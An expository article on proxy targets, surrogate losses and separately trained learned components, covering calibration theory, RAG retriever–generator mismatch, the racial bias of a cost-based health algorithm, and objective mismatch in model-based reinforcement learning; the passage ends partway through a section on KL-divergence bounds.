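# Proxy objectives and decomposition in systems built from learned components

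## Learned components, their training objectives and the systems they serve

A learned component is a part of a software system whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand. Examples include the pedestrian detector in a car, the speech recogniser in a virtual assistant and the ranking model behind a search page. Large products usually contain many. Kästner, Kang and Apel (*Feature Interactions on Steroids*, 2021) point to 18 machine-learned models in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, and Wu, Guo and colleagues (*Fixes That Fail*, 2021) describe systems that may contain thousands.

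Each of these parts has a local objective, the quantity that its training increases or decreases. The designers have a system objective, which is what they want from the whole system, such as a car that arrives without hitting anyone. Developers train the car's pedestrian detector only to mark pedestrians in pictures, and hope that good parts will make a good system. The question is when optimising the parts also optimises the system.

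### How engineers train a component

Training starts from examples. Each example pairs an input $x$, such as a camera image, with a target $y$, such as the positions of the pedestrians in it. The model is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, of which there may be billions. Given an image, it outputs a prediction, and a loss function $\ell$ turns the gap between prediction and target into a single number. Training then searches for parameters that make the average loss over the $N$ examples small:

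$$\hat L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),\,y_n\big)$$

For neural networks, the search for good parameter values usually uses gradient descent. The computer works out how a small increase in each parameter would change the loss, moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Backpropagation calculates these effects by working backwards from the loss through each step of the calculation. It depends on the steps being smooth, so that a small change in a step's input produces a small change in its output.

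A low loss on the training examples is little evidence that a model will do well on new inputs, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its examples. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, defines this overfitting as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. Engineers therefore hold some examples back as a test set and measure the error on them. This test error is a fair estimate of future error if future inputs come from the same source as the test examples and in the same proportions.

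Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a component's training or test data and those it receives in use. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train whose vision model accurately detects adults on the track but misses children and unicyclists, because the training data contained neither.

### The system as a graph

Wu and colleagues represent a system as a directed acyclic graph. Every vertex is a model, and an arrow from $v$ to $w$ means that $w$ takes the output of $v$ as an input. "Acyclic" means that no path of arrows leads back to its start. If a path runs from $v$ to $w$, then $v$ is upstream of $w$ and $w$ is downstream of $v$. Write $x^{(w)}$ for the part of the raw input that goes straight to $w$, and $\mathcal P_w$ for the models with an arrow into $w$. The output at $w$ is then

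$$f_w(x)=w\big(x^{(w)},\ \{f_v(x): v\in\mathcal P_w\}\big)$$

Each vertex has its own training set, test set and test loss. The graph thus represents a decomposition of the system's task into subtasks, with one component for each.

Retrieval-augmented generation is a useful example with only two vertices, a retriever and a language model. When a user asks a question, the retriever scores each document in a collection for relevance and passes the top few to the language model, which generates an answer from the question and those documents. The retriever is upstream, and its local objective is relevance. A common test score for it, nDCG, rises as relevant documents move towards the top of the list. The system objective is a correct and complete answer.

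The arrow means that some of the inputs to $w$ come from $v$, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, those inputs can change while the test set for $w$ stays fixed. A lone model does not have this complication. Replacing the retriever, for example, changes which documents the language model receives. An upstream update can therefore cause a distribution shift for everything downstream, even if nothing outside the system has changed.

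### Training loss, test error and the success of the whole

A retriever that memorises which documents go with which training questions can fail on fresh ones, and test sets exist to expose this. Even if a retriever does well on fresh questions, its top five documents may all state the same fact. The test score is high because every document is relevant, but half of the question goes unanswered. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about report writing, where a document is redundant if the language model has already processed another with the same content.

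Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, measured how much of a retriever's relevance reaches the answer. They defined the utility of a set of documents as the relative change in answer quality that the documents bring. If $P_k$ is the quality of the answer with $k$ documents and $P_0$ its quality with none,

$$U=\frac{P_k-P_0}{P_0}$$

so a negative value means that the documents did harm. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and standard collections of test queries over 8.8 million passages, they found a positive but small correlation between relevance and utility, and the correlation shrank as they added more documents. Better retrievers still generally gave better answers. The numbers deserve some caution, since the study scored an answer by its similarity to passages that human assessors had marked as relevant, which is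 itself a stand-in for a good answer.

The choice of local measure matters a good deal. Samuel and colleagues compared 15 text retrieval set-ups across four ways of generating the answer. Scores that reward a retriever for covering many distinct facts tracked the coverage of the final answer consistently, and much better than relevance scores did. Retrieval coverage and answer coverage were both measured against the same assessors' lists of facts, which probably accounts for some of the agreement. The link was strongest where the retriever and the generator had aligned objectives. It was weaker in pipelines where the language model can search again with new queries and partly make up for a poor retriever.

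A system can also succeed with a faulty component. Driverless trains usually run on fenced track, their doors have pressure sensors, and platform doors open only when a train is in the station. *Planning for Mistakes* explains that these guardrails protect passengers even when a vision model fails.

Often no formula captures how well the whole system works. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied an image-captioning system whose developers had trained its three learned components individually. A detector lists words for the things in a picture, a language model composes 500 candidate sentences from those words without access to the picture, and a ranker picks the sentence that fits best. The researchers had to rely on people to evaluate the system, and crowdworkers found 57.8% of its captions for 1,000 images satisfactory. None of the components'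 losses includes this satisfaction rate.

Where a system makes decisions, regret is a natural measure of its success. Regret is how much worse the outcome is than the best that was available. If $A$ is the set of possible actions, $V(a)$ the value of what follows from action $a$, and $\hat a$ the action the system takes,

$$\text{regret}=\max_{a\in A}V(a)-V(\hat a)$$

Suppose two roads take 30 and 40 minutes. A forecaster that predicts 50 and 60 is wrong by 20 minutes on each, but a driver who relies on it still takes the faster road, so the regret is zero. If the forecaster instead predicts 36 and 35, it is wrong by only 6 and 5 minutes, but the driver takes the slower road and the regret is ten minutes.

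### Why engineers train the parts separately

Wu and colleagues give several reasons why builders of large systems often cannot train all their models together on the system objective. Joint training would be the obvious remedy for these problems, since it computes the loss at the end of the graph and backpropagates it through every model at once.

Ownership is the most obvious obstacle to training a component for the system it serves. A model may belong to a cloud provider, whose customers can use it but cannot change it. Boundaries between teams in a single firm can be just as hard to cross, and sometimes nobody has defined them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, draws on their work at Google to describe "undeclared consumers". One team writes its model's predictions to a log, and other teams build on the log without telling anyone. The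 model's owners can hardly train it to serve users they do not know about.

Training schedules also differ between components. A firm may update its personalisation models every few hours to keep up with changing tastes, but retraining a large language model that often is impractical. New downstream models may also keep appearing long after the upstream model is finished, for instance one for each user who signs up.

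Gradients cannot pass through some components. A decision tree splits its inputs at thresholds, so a tiny change in an input usually leaves the output unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. The slope is therefore zero or undefined, and backpropagation cannot use it. Selecting the top five documents from a list causes the same problem. In other cases the obstacle is practical, such as two models in incompatible software frameworks or training data in different data centres.

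One model may serve many others. An upstream model that serves a thousand others would receive a thousand training signals, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each.

Enough time and money can overcome the obstacle of incompatible frameworks, but a customer cannot send gradients into a model that a supplier keeps closed. Separate training also has advantages when joint training is possible. Kästner and colleagues note that independent teams can work on each part of the captioning system with whatever technique suits it, and can reuse the detector elsewhere. Testing parts alone is also cheaper. Samuel and colleagues observe that human judgements of documents can be reused to test the next retriever, while judgements of generated text are hard to reuse.

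### The missing specification

Programmers also assemble ordinary software from parts that strangers wrote, and they seldom feel a need to rewrite all the parts together because they can rely on specifications. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, divide a specification into a statement of what the task should accomplish and a way to verify that an output accomplishes it. The instruction "solve $x^3-x=0$" supplies both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. Their larger example is a database engine, in which an optimiser rearranges a query so that it runs faster. The optimiser may change the query's speed but must never change its result, so one team can replace the optimiser without studying the rest of the engine.

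Léon Bottou, a researcher at Facebook, argued in his keynote at the 2015 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Two big challenges in machine learning*, that trained models offer only "weak contracts" (Bottou, 2015). His slides compare a sorting routine, which still works when a programmer finds an inventive use for it and feeds it strange data, with an object recogniser, which outputs nonsense when a new use gives it images unlike those in its test set. The recogniser's maker may have advertised an error below 1% on 1,000 categories of object, but that figure was true of one particular test set and no longer applies when the images change.

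The weakness is not an oversight by the maker, because engineers need machine learning in exactly the cases where they cannot write down the desired behaviour, as Sculley and colleagues observe. Bottou illustrates this with two questions about a drawing. A programmer can write an algorithm that decides whether a shape is connected, and prove it correct, because connectedness has a mathematical definition. Looking like a mouse has no such definition, so the programmer must rely on rough rules or on learning from examples. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) treats this lack of a specification as an obstacle to safety assurance. It argues that training cannot replace verification, because training makes a model correct only with respect to the training set, and even then only as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow.

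Kästner and colleagues compare the captioning system with tax software to show what is lost when components have no specifications. In tax software, one module computes income, another deductions, and a third the text of the return. Each module's output is right or wrong given its inputs, so correct modules produce a correct return, and developers can trace an error in the return to the module at fault. The captioning system, by contrast, produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a picture with no blender in it. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and the ranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. None of these components violated a specification, because none had one. Their developers could report only average accuracy, which does not combine across components as correctness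 does. The ranker's accuracy holds for the population of sentences in its tests, but the upstream components determine which sentences it actually receives.

The contrast between conventional and learned components is not absolute. Kästner and colleagues concede that most real specifications are informal or unwritten, and that conventional components also conflict. In telephone systems, for example, engineers developed call forwarding and call waiting separately, and the two features conflict when a call reaches a busy line. Kästner and colleagues reply that a programmer could in principle still write the specification when a dispute arose. Learned components can also have partial specifications. For instance, developers can force a language model's output into a fixed format, although Stoica and colleagues note that this mostly constrains the syntax and leaves the meaning open.

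Bottou's slides describe a further problem that carefully specifying a finished model's contract would not solve. He imagines two competent teams working on a web page. The red team chooses which items to recommend and includes a few random ones to learn whether users like them. The blue team chooses fonts to emphasise what users will like. The blue team's model soon finds that the random recommendations are poor and shows them in small type, so few users click on them. The red team concludes that its experiments have nothing left to discover and cuts them back. Both teams have followed their local objectives sensibly, but the page has lost its means of finding better content. An acyclic graph of models cannot represent this feedback loop, because the loop runs through the users and back into the training data.

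Let $\ell_v$ be the test loss of component $v$, and let $L$ be the loss of the whole system, however its designers measure it. The hope behind separate training is that replacing $v$ with a component that has a lower $\ell_v$ will also lower $L$, or at worst leave it unchanged. Wu and colleagues report that upstream improvements often do help downstream, but they also construct cases, which they call self-defeating improvements, where an upstream improvement makes the whole system worse even after all downstream components have been retrained. The problem is to determine what must be true of the local losses, and of the connections between components, for a reduction in $\ell_v$ not to increase $L$.

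## How a proxy loss stands in for a goal

Some of the gap between $\ell_v$ and $L$ exists even in a system with a single component. Suppose a hospital can offer extra nursing care to a few hundred patients and wants to pick those who would benefit most. Past records do not show how much anyone would have benefited, so the developers train a model to predict something the records do contain, such as each patient's medical bills in the following year. The bills are a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of the one that matters. To score the predictions, the developers often choose a surrogate loss, which is easier to train on than the error measure they care about. They can average this loss only over a finite sample of past patients.

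A target stands in for the goal, a loss stands in for the target, and the loss is computed on a sample. A larger sample reduces errors caused by chance patterns in the data, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen loss or target.

### Surrogate losses

The theory of surrogate losses is most complete for sorting inputs into two classes. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the model outputs a score $f(x)$, and the sign of the score is the predicted class. The prediction is right when the margin $m=y\,f(x)$ is positive. The natural measure of performance is the error rate $R(f)$, the probability that the sign is wrong. Gradient descent cannot use the error rate because it changes only in jumps. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that finding the model with the fewest training errors is also computationally intractable for many kinds of model.

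Engineers therefore minimise the average of some function $\phi(m)$ of the margin $m$ that is large for negative margins and small for positive ones. Common choices are the hinge loss $\max(1-m,0)$, the exponential loss $e^{-m}$ and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$. All three are convex, so with a linear model a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not also a global one.

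The danger is that the scores with the lowest surrogate loss might have the wrong signs. To rule this out, take a single input whose label is $+1$ with probability $\eta$. A score of $\alpha$ has the expected surrogate loss

$$C_\eta(\alpha)=\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

Bartlett and colleagues call $\phi$ classification-calibrated if, for every $\eta$ other than ½, a score that is zero or has the wrong sign leaves $C_\eta$ strictly above its lowest possible value. The exponential loss is calibrated because its best score is $\tfrac12\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which is positive exactly when $\eta$ exceeds ½. A convex $\phi$ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative.

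That condition is mild, but some reasonable-looking losses fail it. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals $e^{-2m}$ for margins up to zero and $e^{-m}$ above, which is convex and decreasing but has a kink at zero. If $\eta$ is between one third and two thirds, the best score under this loss is exactly 0. Even a perfectly trained model would give the same score to an input with a 40% chance of being positive and one with a 60% chance.

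Calibration describes a perfect minimiser, and real models are imperfect. The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers these too. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve. It is above zero if the same input can come with either label. Let $R_\phi(f)$ be the expected surrogate loss of $f$, and $R_\phi^*$ its lowest possible value. Then for every $f$ and every distribution of the data,

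$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\ \le\ R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*$$

where $\psi$ depends only on the choice of $\phi$. For a calibrated loss, $\psi$ is zero at zero and positive above it, so as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, the error rate must approach its own.

The shape of $\psi$ determines how strong the guarantee is. $\psi(\theta)$ is $\theta$ for the hinge loss, $\theta^2$ for the squared hinge loss and $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ for the exponential loss. If the surrogate loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the error rate is within 1 percentage point of the best possible for the hinge loss, 10 points for the squared hinge and about 14 for the exponential. These worst-case bounds tighten when few inputs have an $\eta$ close to ½. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that for smooth surrogates in general, the bound scales with the square root of the surrogate loss's distance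 from its minimum when that distance is small, so making the bound ten times tighter requires bringing the surrogate loss a hundred times closer to its minimum.

### Narrow model classes and finite samples

The minimum $R_\phi^*$ ranges over all functions, including ones that no actual model could represent. An engineer searches a particular class $F$, such as linear models or networks of a certain size, and obtains some $\hat f$ from a finite sample. The right-hand side of the bound then splits in two:

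$$R_\phi(\hat f)-R_\phi^*=\underbrace{\Big(R_\phi(\hat f)-\min_{g\in F}R_\phi(g)\Big)}_{\text{finite sample}}+\underbrace{\Big(\min_{g\in F}R_\phi(g)-R_\phi^*\Big)}_{\text{narrow class}}$$

The sample term shrinks with more data. If the training average is within $\varepsilon$ of the true expected loss for every model in the class, the term is at most $2\varepsilon$. In this simple argument, $\varepsilon$ falls no faster than $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples, so halving it takes about four times the data. As with test error, this holds only if the data distribution doesn't shift.

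More data cannot shrink the class term, and if that term is large the bound permits a terrible classifier. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, constructed a simple case, which needs only 100 points on a line:

- 45 points at $x=0.01$ with label $+1$, and 45 at $x=-0.01$ with label $-1$
- 5 points at $x=-1$ with label $+1$, and 5 at $x=1$ with label $-1$

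The model is linear, with score $wx$. Any positive $w$ classifies the 90 inner points correctly and makes 10 errors. Now start from $w=0$ and increase $w$ slightly. The margin of each inner point rises by only 0.01 of the change in $w$, a total of 0.9 over the 90 points. The margin of each outer point falls by the full change, a total of 10. Every calibrated convex loss has the same negative slope for all the points at the start, so the total loss goes up. Training therefore makes $w$ negative, and the resulting classifier is wrong on 90 points out of 100, although a linear rule with 10 errors was available. (Adding a constant to the score does not help, because the data are symmetric.)

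With the same loss, a model that could treat the four locations separately would make no errors here. The guarantee also holds again for linear models if the good rule has a wide enough margin. Ben-David and colleagues proved that if some linear rule classifies all but a fraction $\nu$ of the points correctly with a margin of at least $M$, minimising the hinge loss gives an error rate below $(1+1/M)\,\nu$. No convex loss can improve this bound by more than a factor of about two, and the squared and exponential losses can do much worse when $M$ is small. In the 100-point example, $M$ is 0.01 and $\nu$ is 0.1, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

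Researchers have disagreed about what causes such failures. Long and Servedio had shown that, on a data set of four points, any amount of random label noise can make the linear model that minimizes a convex loss no more accurate than a coin toss. Many later papers treated this result as an argument against convex losses. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) kept the losses and changed the model. Their training algorithm still fails on these data with linear models, but with decision trees it learns the best possible predictor at any noise level. They conclude that the linear model class was the weakest part, though they also warn against blaming the loss, the algorithm or the model alone.

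Zhong argues that a guarantee stated for all functions is not relevant to a restricted class, and derives bounds that compare a model with the best in its own class. Zhong also proves that a standard family of convex losses has no useful bound of this kind, under mild assumptions, for classifiers that must withstand small deliberate changes to their inputs. Widening the class is often the easier remedy, but a wider class needs more data to keep the sample term small.

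### Forecasts and the decisions they serve

The error rate treats all mistakes alike, whereas most decisions have unequal costs. Suppose a shop sells no units of a product on six days in ten and has demand for ten units on the other four. It must order before it knows which kind of day it will be. Each missing unit costs 3 and each leftover unit costs 1. For an order $q$ between 0 and 10, the expected cost is

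$$0.6\cdot 1\cdot q+0.4\cdot 3\cdot(10-q)=12-0.6\,q$$

This falls until $q=10$, so the shop should order ten units every day. A forecaster that minimises absolute error would predict the median demand, 0, and one that minimises squared error would predict the mean, 4.

| Forecast, used as the order | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 | 12 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 24 | 9.6 |
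| 10 | 6 | 60 | 6 |

A forecast of 0 minimizes absolute error, a forecast of 4 minimizes squared error, and a forecast of 10 minimizes expected cost. Of the three, 10 is the worst by both of the usual error measures, so a team that compared forecasters on either measure would reject the one that saves the shop the most money. A better model or more data would not help, because the forecasts of 0 and 4 already use the exact distribution of demand.

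A developer who knows the shop's costs could train on them directly, but the resulting forecast of 10 would suit only shops with similar costs. If leftovers cost 3 and missing units cost 1, the best order is 0. The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 would serve both shops. In general, anyone who knows the true probability $p(y\mid x)$ of each outcome can find the best action by minimising their own expected cost,

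$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,c(a,y)$$

over actions $a$, where $c(a,y)$ is what action $a$ costs them if $y$ happens. The forecaster does not need to know $c$, or even who the users are. This is attractive for an upstream component with many consumers, some of them unknown to its owners.

A loss for probability forecasts is also called a scoring rule. It is proper if reporting the true probability minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if nothing else does. In the notation of Mansour and colleagues, if an event has true probability $v$ and the forecast is $u$, a forecast has expected loss

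$$L(u,v)=v\,\ell_1(u)+(1-v)\,\ell_{-1}(u)$$

where $\ell_1$ applies if the event happens and $\ell_{-1}$ if it does not. With squared loss this is $v(1-u)^2+(1-v)u^2$. Its slope in $u$ is $2(u-v)$, which is zero only at $u=v$, so squared loss is strictly proper. Logarithmic loss is too. Absolute loss gives $v+(1-2v)u$ instead, and for any $v$ below ½ the minimum is at $u=0$. A model trained to perfection on absolute loss would therefore report a 40% chance as impossible.

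Squared loss was unsuitable for the shop because the output there was a single predicted quantity, which discards most of the distribution of demand. It is proper here because the output is a probability for each outcome, so the whole distribution is kept.

Proper losses have limits. The minimum is at the true probabilities only if the model class can represent them, and the failures that Mansour and colleagues analysed involved proper losses. The true probability also depends on the inputs. A forecaster given only the day of the week can be exactly right about Saturdays in general but much less useful than one also given the weather. The argument also assumes that the user's action does not change the outcome. Finally, the probabilities help a decision-maker only if the decision should depend on the target they describe.

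### Medical cost in place of medical need

A well-documented failure of a proxy target comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that health systems use to select patients for "high-risk care management", a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year.

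Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to diagnoses, laboratory results and bills. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

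The algorithm predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients later cost \$5,147 and White patients \$4,995, and the two groups' costs were also close at the other scores. But costs reflected illness differently in the two groups. Black patients cost \$1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to several possible reasons, including barriers to care such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

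Even a model that predicted every bill to the dollar would have the same fault. It would give a Black patient and a white patient with the same bill the same score, although the Black patient would on average be sicker. Making the model better at predicting cost could not remove this difference.

Changing the target could. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same data, with a different label for each, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

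| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of which outcome to train on nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. All three models predicted every outcome reasonably well, including those they had not trained on, so an engineer who looked only at the usual accuracy figures might have thought the choice unimportant. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

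Doctors reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile, so they could in principle have corrected the algorithm's bias, but they corrected little of it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

Chronic conditions are a better proxy, but still a proxy. The programme should go to the patients it would help most, and everyone involved assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, points out that the health system's actual goal may have been to cut costs, regardless of who benefited. In that case the target matched the goal reasonably well, and the objection is to the goal.

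### Misreading the quantity behind a signal

Developers sometimes hope to avoid this problem by building the quantity they care about into the model as a hidden variable $z$. A model of medical need might assume that a patient's records $x$ reflect a need $z$, and that the need produces the bill $y$. Training still compares only the bills with the data, so it adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to improve

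$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_z p_\theta(y,z\mid x)$$

The sum runs over every possible $z$, and very different accounts of $z$ can give the same predictions of $y$.

If the model is well specified, meaning that some value of $\theta$ reproduces the true distribution, then under certain technical conditions enough data will recover that value. If it is misspecified, good predictions are weak evidence that it has inferred $z$ correctly. Suppose $z$ is meant to represent how much care a patient needs, and two patients each need \$10,000 of care. One receives all of it, and the other, who lives far from a clinic, receives 60%. A model that assumes everyone receives the care they need could learn from their records to predict bills of \$10,000 and \$6,000, both exactly right. It would then wrongly infer that the second patient needs only \$6,000 of care, because its $z$ measures care received rather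 than need.

This differs from overfitting because the predictions already have no error, so more data of the same kind would not help. A change in circumstances would expose the mistake, for instance if a clinic opened near the second patient and the bill rose to \$10,000. Even a single coefficient can lack a true value when the model is misspecified. The best straight line through the curve $y=x^2$ has a slope of 1 if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 5 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 3. Each line predicts fairly well on its own range, but neither slope describes the whole curve. Testing a model under several conditions is therefore a better check on a hidden quantity than measuring a low test error under one.

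### The case for proxies

A developer who rejects a flawed proxy still needs a target to train on. Obermeyer and colleagues describe cost as a reasonable choice. Part of the programme's purpose was to save money, insurance claims measure costs well, and health has no single precise measure. Cost was also a standard choice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

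Some goals are impossible to observe. Police forces that try to predict crime usually train their models on arrests, although many crimes never lead to one and officers choose whom to arrest. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* criticises this "target of convenience" but accepts that nobody can record all crime. Even a complete record would not be enough for police who want to reduce crime, because they would also need to know how much patrols deter it, which takes experiments to find out.

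Other goals produce evidence too late or too rarely. A university learns how well an applicant does only years after admitting them. Driverless trains hit so few people that collisions are almost useless as training examples, but any labelled image of a person on the track can be used. In such cases, there is often no realistic training signal other than a proxy.

Besides making training fast, minimising a suitable surrogate loss can give a guarantee about new data. Bartlett and colleagues note that this can be true even for some classes of model so flexible that minimising the number of training errors gives no such guarantee.

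An explicit target is easier to dispute than an informal judgement. The fairness textbook cites work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on how American housing authorities allocate assistance. The authorities' hand-written rules prioritised veterans over households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic aim, and the authorities rarely explained why. To train a model, they would have had to agree on a target and write it down, so outsiders could have seen what they had chosen to predict. The target could still be a poor one, and its past correlation with the goal may weaken once a system selects strongly for high scores.

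## Why a low average error does not protect the system's decisions

Selecting for high scores can go wrong even when the target is the right one, because the scores are only estimates. Suppose a system has to choose one option from a set, and a learned component estimates the value $V(a)$ of each option $a$ as $\hat V(a)$. Call the best option $a^*$, and let $\hat a$ be the option with the highest estimate, which the system takes. The regret is then a sum of three parts:

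$$V(a^*)-V(\hat a)=\big[V(a^*)-\hat V(a^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(a^*)-\hat V(\hat a)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat a)-V(\hat a)\big]$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because no option has a higher estimate than $\hat a$. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, each of the other two brackets is at most $\varepsilon$, so the system loses at most $2\varepsilon$. It can lose exactly that much. For example, if $\varepsilon=1$, an option worth 10 and an option worth 8 can both have an estimate of 9, and the system loses 2 if it picks the worse one.

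### Worst-case error and average error

This guarantee requires a limit on the error at every option, but a test error is an average. For example, a component might estimate the values of 1,000 options and get 999 exactly right, the best of which is worth 1. It estimates the remaining option at 2 when it is worth −10. The mean absolute error is only $12/1000=0.012$, but the system picks the option with the highest estimate, so it takes the bad option every time, with a regret of 11.

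The average does guarantee something. With a mean error of 0.012, at most 1.2% of the options can have an error above 1, so the estimate for an option picked at random is probably good. But the system does not pick at random. Let $p(a)$ be the frequency of option $a$ in the test, $q(a)$ the frequency with which the system takes it, and $e(a)$ the absolute error of its estimate. Then

$$\sum_a q(a)\,e(a)\ \le\ \Big(\max_a\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\Big)\sum_a p(a)\,e(a)$$

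In the example, the bad option makes up a thousandth of the test but all of the system's choices, a distribution shift that the system causes by choosing. The ratio of these two shares is 1,000, and multiplying it by the average error of 0.012 gives 12, the error at the chosen option. With a million options, the ratio could be a million.

A machine that sorts every letter by its postcode acts on all its predictions alike, so its ratio is close to 1 and its average error is a fair measure of its performance. Average error becomes less reliable as a measure when a downstream component searches through many predictions and acts on an extreme one.

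### Dynamics models that predict well and control badly

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name objective mismatch to cases where improving a component's training objective does not improve the task it serves. They studied systems that learn to control something, such as a robot, with the help of a dynamics model. Given a state $s$ and an action $a$, the dynamics model predicts the next state $s'$. A planner downstream of it tries out many sequences of actions inside the model and selects the one with the highest predicted reward. The two components have different objectives:

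$$\text{model: } \max_\theta \sum_{n}\log p_\theta(s'_n\mid s_n,a_n)\qquad\qquad \text{planner: } \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}}\ \mathbb E\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)$$

The reward $r$ appears only in the planner's objective. Logarithmic loss is proper, so the true dynamics minimize its expected value, and a model that matched them everywhere would work for any planner. Real models have errors, and the likelihood penalizes an error on the route to the goal the same way as an error in a state the system never enters.

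Lambert and colleagues tested the link between likelihood and reward on two simulated tasks. In cartpole, a moving cart has to balance a pole, and in half-cheetah, a two-legged figure has to run. They collected 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models, and measured the average reward that each one earned over ten trials. They also scored each model's likelihood on three datasets per task. These are the correlations between likelihood and reward:

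| Data used to score the model | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| The learning system's own runs | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole space of states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

All six correlations would be close to 1 if better prediction reliably meant better control, but the highest is 0.59, which corresponds to only about a third of the variation in reward.

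Some of the low figures have specific causes. The half-cheetah models form two clusters on the expert data, which Lambert and colleagues connect with early trials that ended in unrecoverable failure. The training data also overlap little with the samples from the whole space, so the bottom row largely measures accuracy in regions that do not matter for the task. The scoring method may also be part of the problem. Likelihood tracked reward more closely when Lambert and colleagues scored the models on whole trajectories instead of shuffled single steps, where one outlier can dominate a batch.

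They also re-ran the controller at successive stages of a model's training. On cartpole data from the whole space, the reward peaked and later declined, while the error on held-out data was still slowly falling after 500 passes through the data. In an ordinary cartpole run, the reward reached its maximum of 180 well before the likelihood stopped improving, so the extra accuracy neither helped nor hurt.

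A deliberate attack showed the gap between likelihood and reward more clearly. Lambert and colleagues took a trained cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, which holds about 1% of the model's parameters, that would lower the reward. They penalized heavily any drop in the likelihood on held-out data. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions were almost the same as before except at one moment, where a small change to the model was enough to alter the outcome. Training for likelihood does nothing to avoid such models, though the attack does not show how often they arise by accident, because ordinary training does not search for low rewards.

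Fitting a model first and then using it for control comes from system identification, a branch of engineering in which the data cover the whole space and are practically unlimited. A system that learns by acting has limited data, clustered around the paths it has already tried.

Lambert and colleagues therefore tried giving more weight to the states that matter by multiplying the loss on each example by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the example's distance from the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but the results varied more on larger datasets. Training only on points very close to the best trajectory made control worse, because the model was then unreliable as soon as the cart strayed. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, which leaves little need for a planner. Weighting states by their reward would avoid this requirement, but it would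 concentrate accuracy around the goal rather than along the route to it.

### What an average can guarantee a planner

A low average prediction error does give a planner some guarantee. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a bound that uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $q$ is from another, $p$:

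$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

It is zero if $q$ and $p$ are identical. If $q$ always picks an option that $p$ picks one time in a thousand, it is $\log 1000\approx 6.9$.

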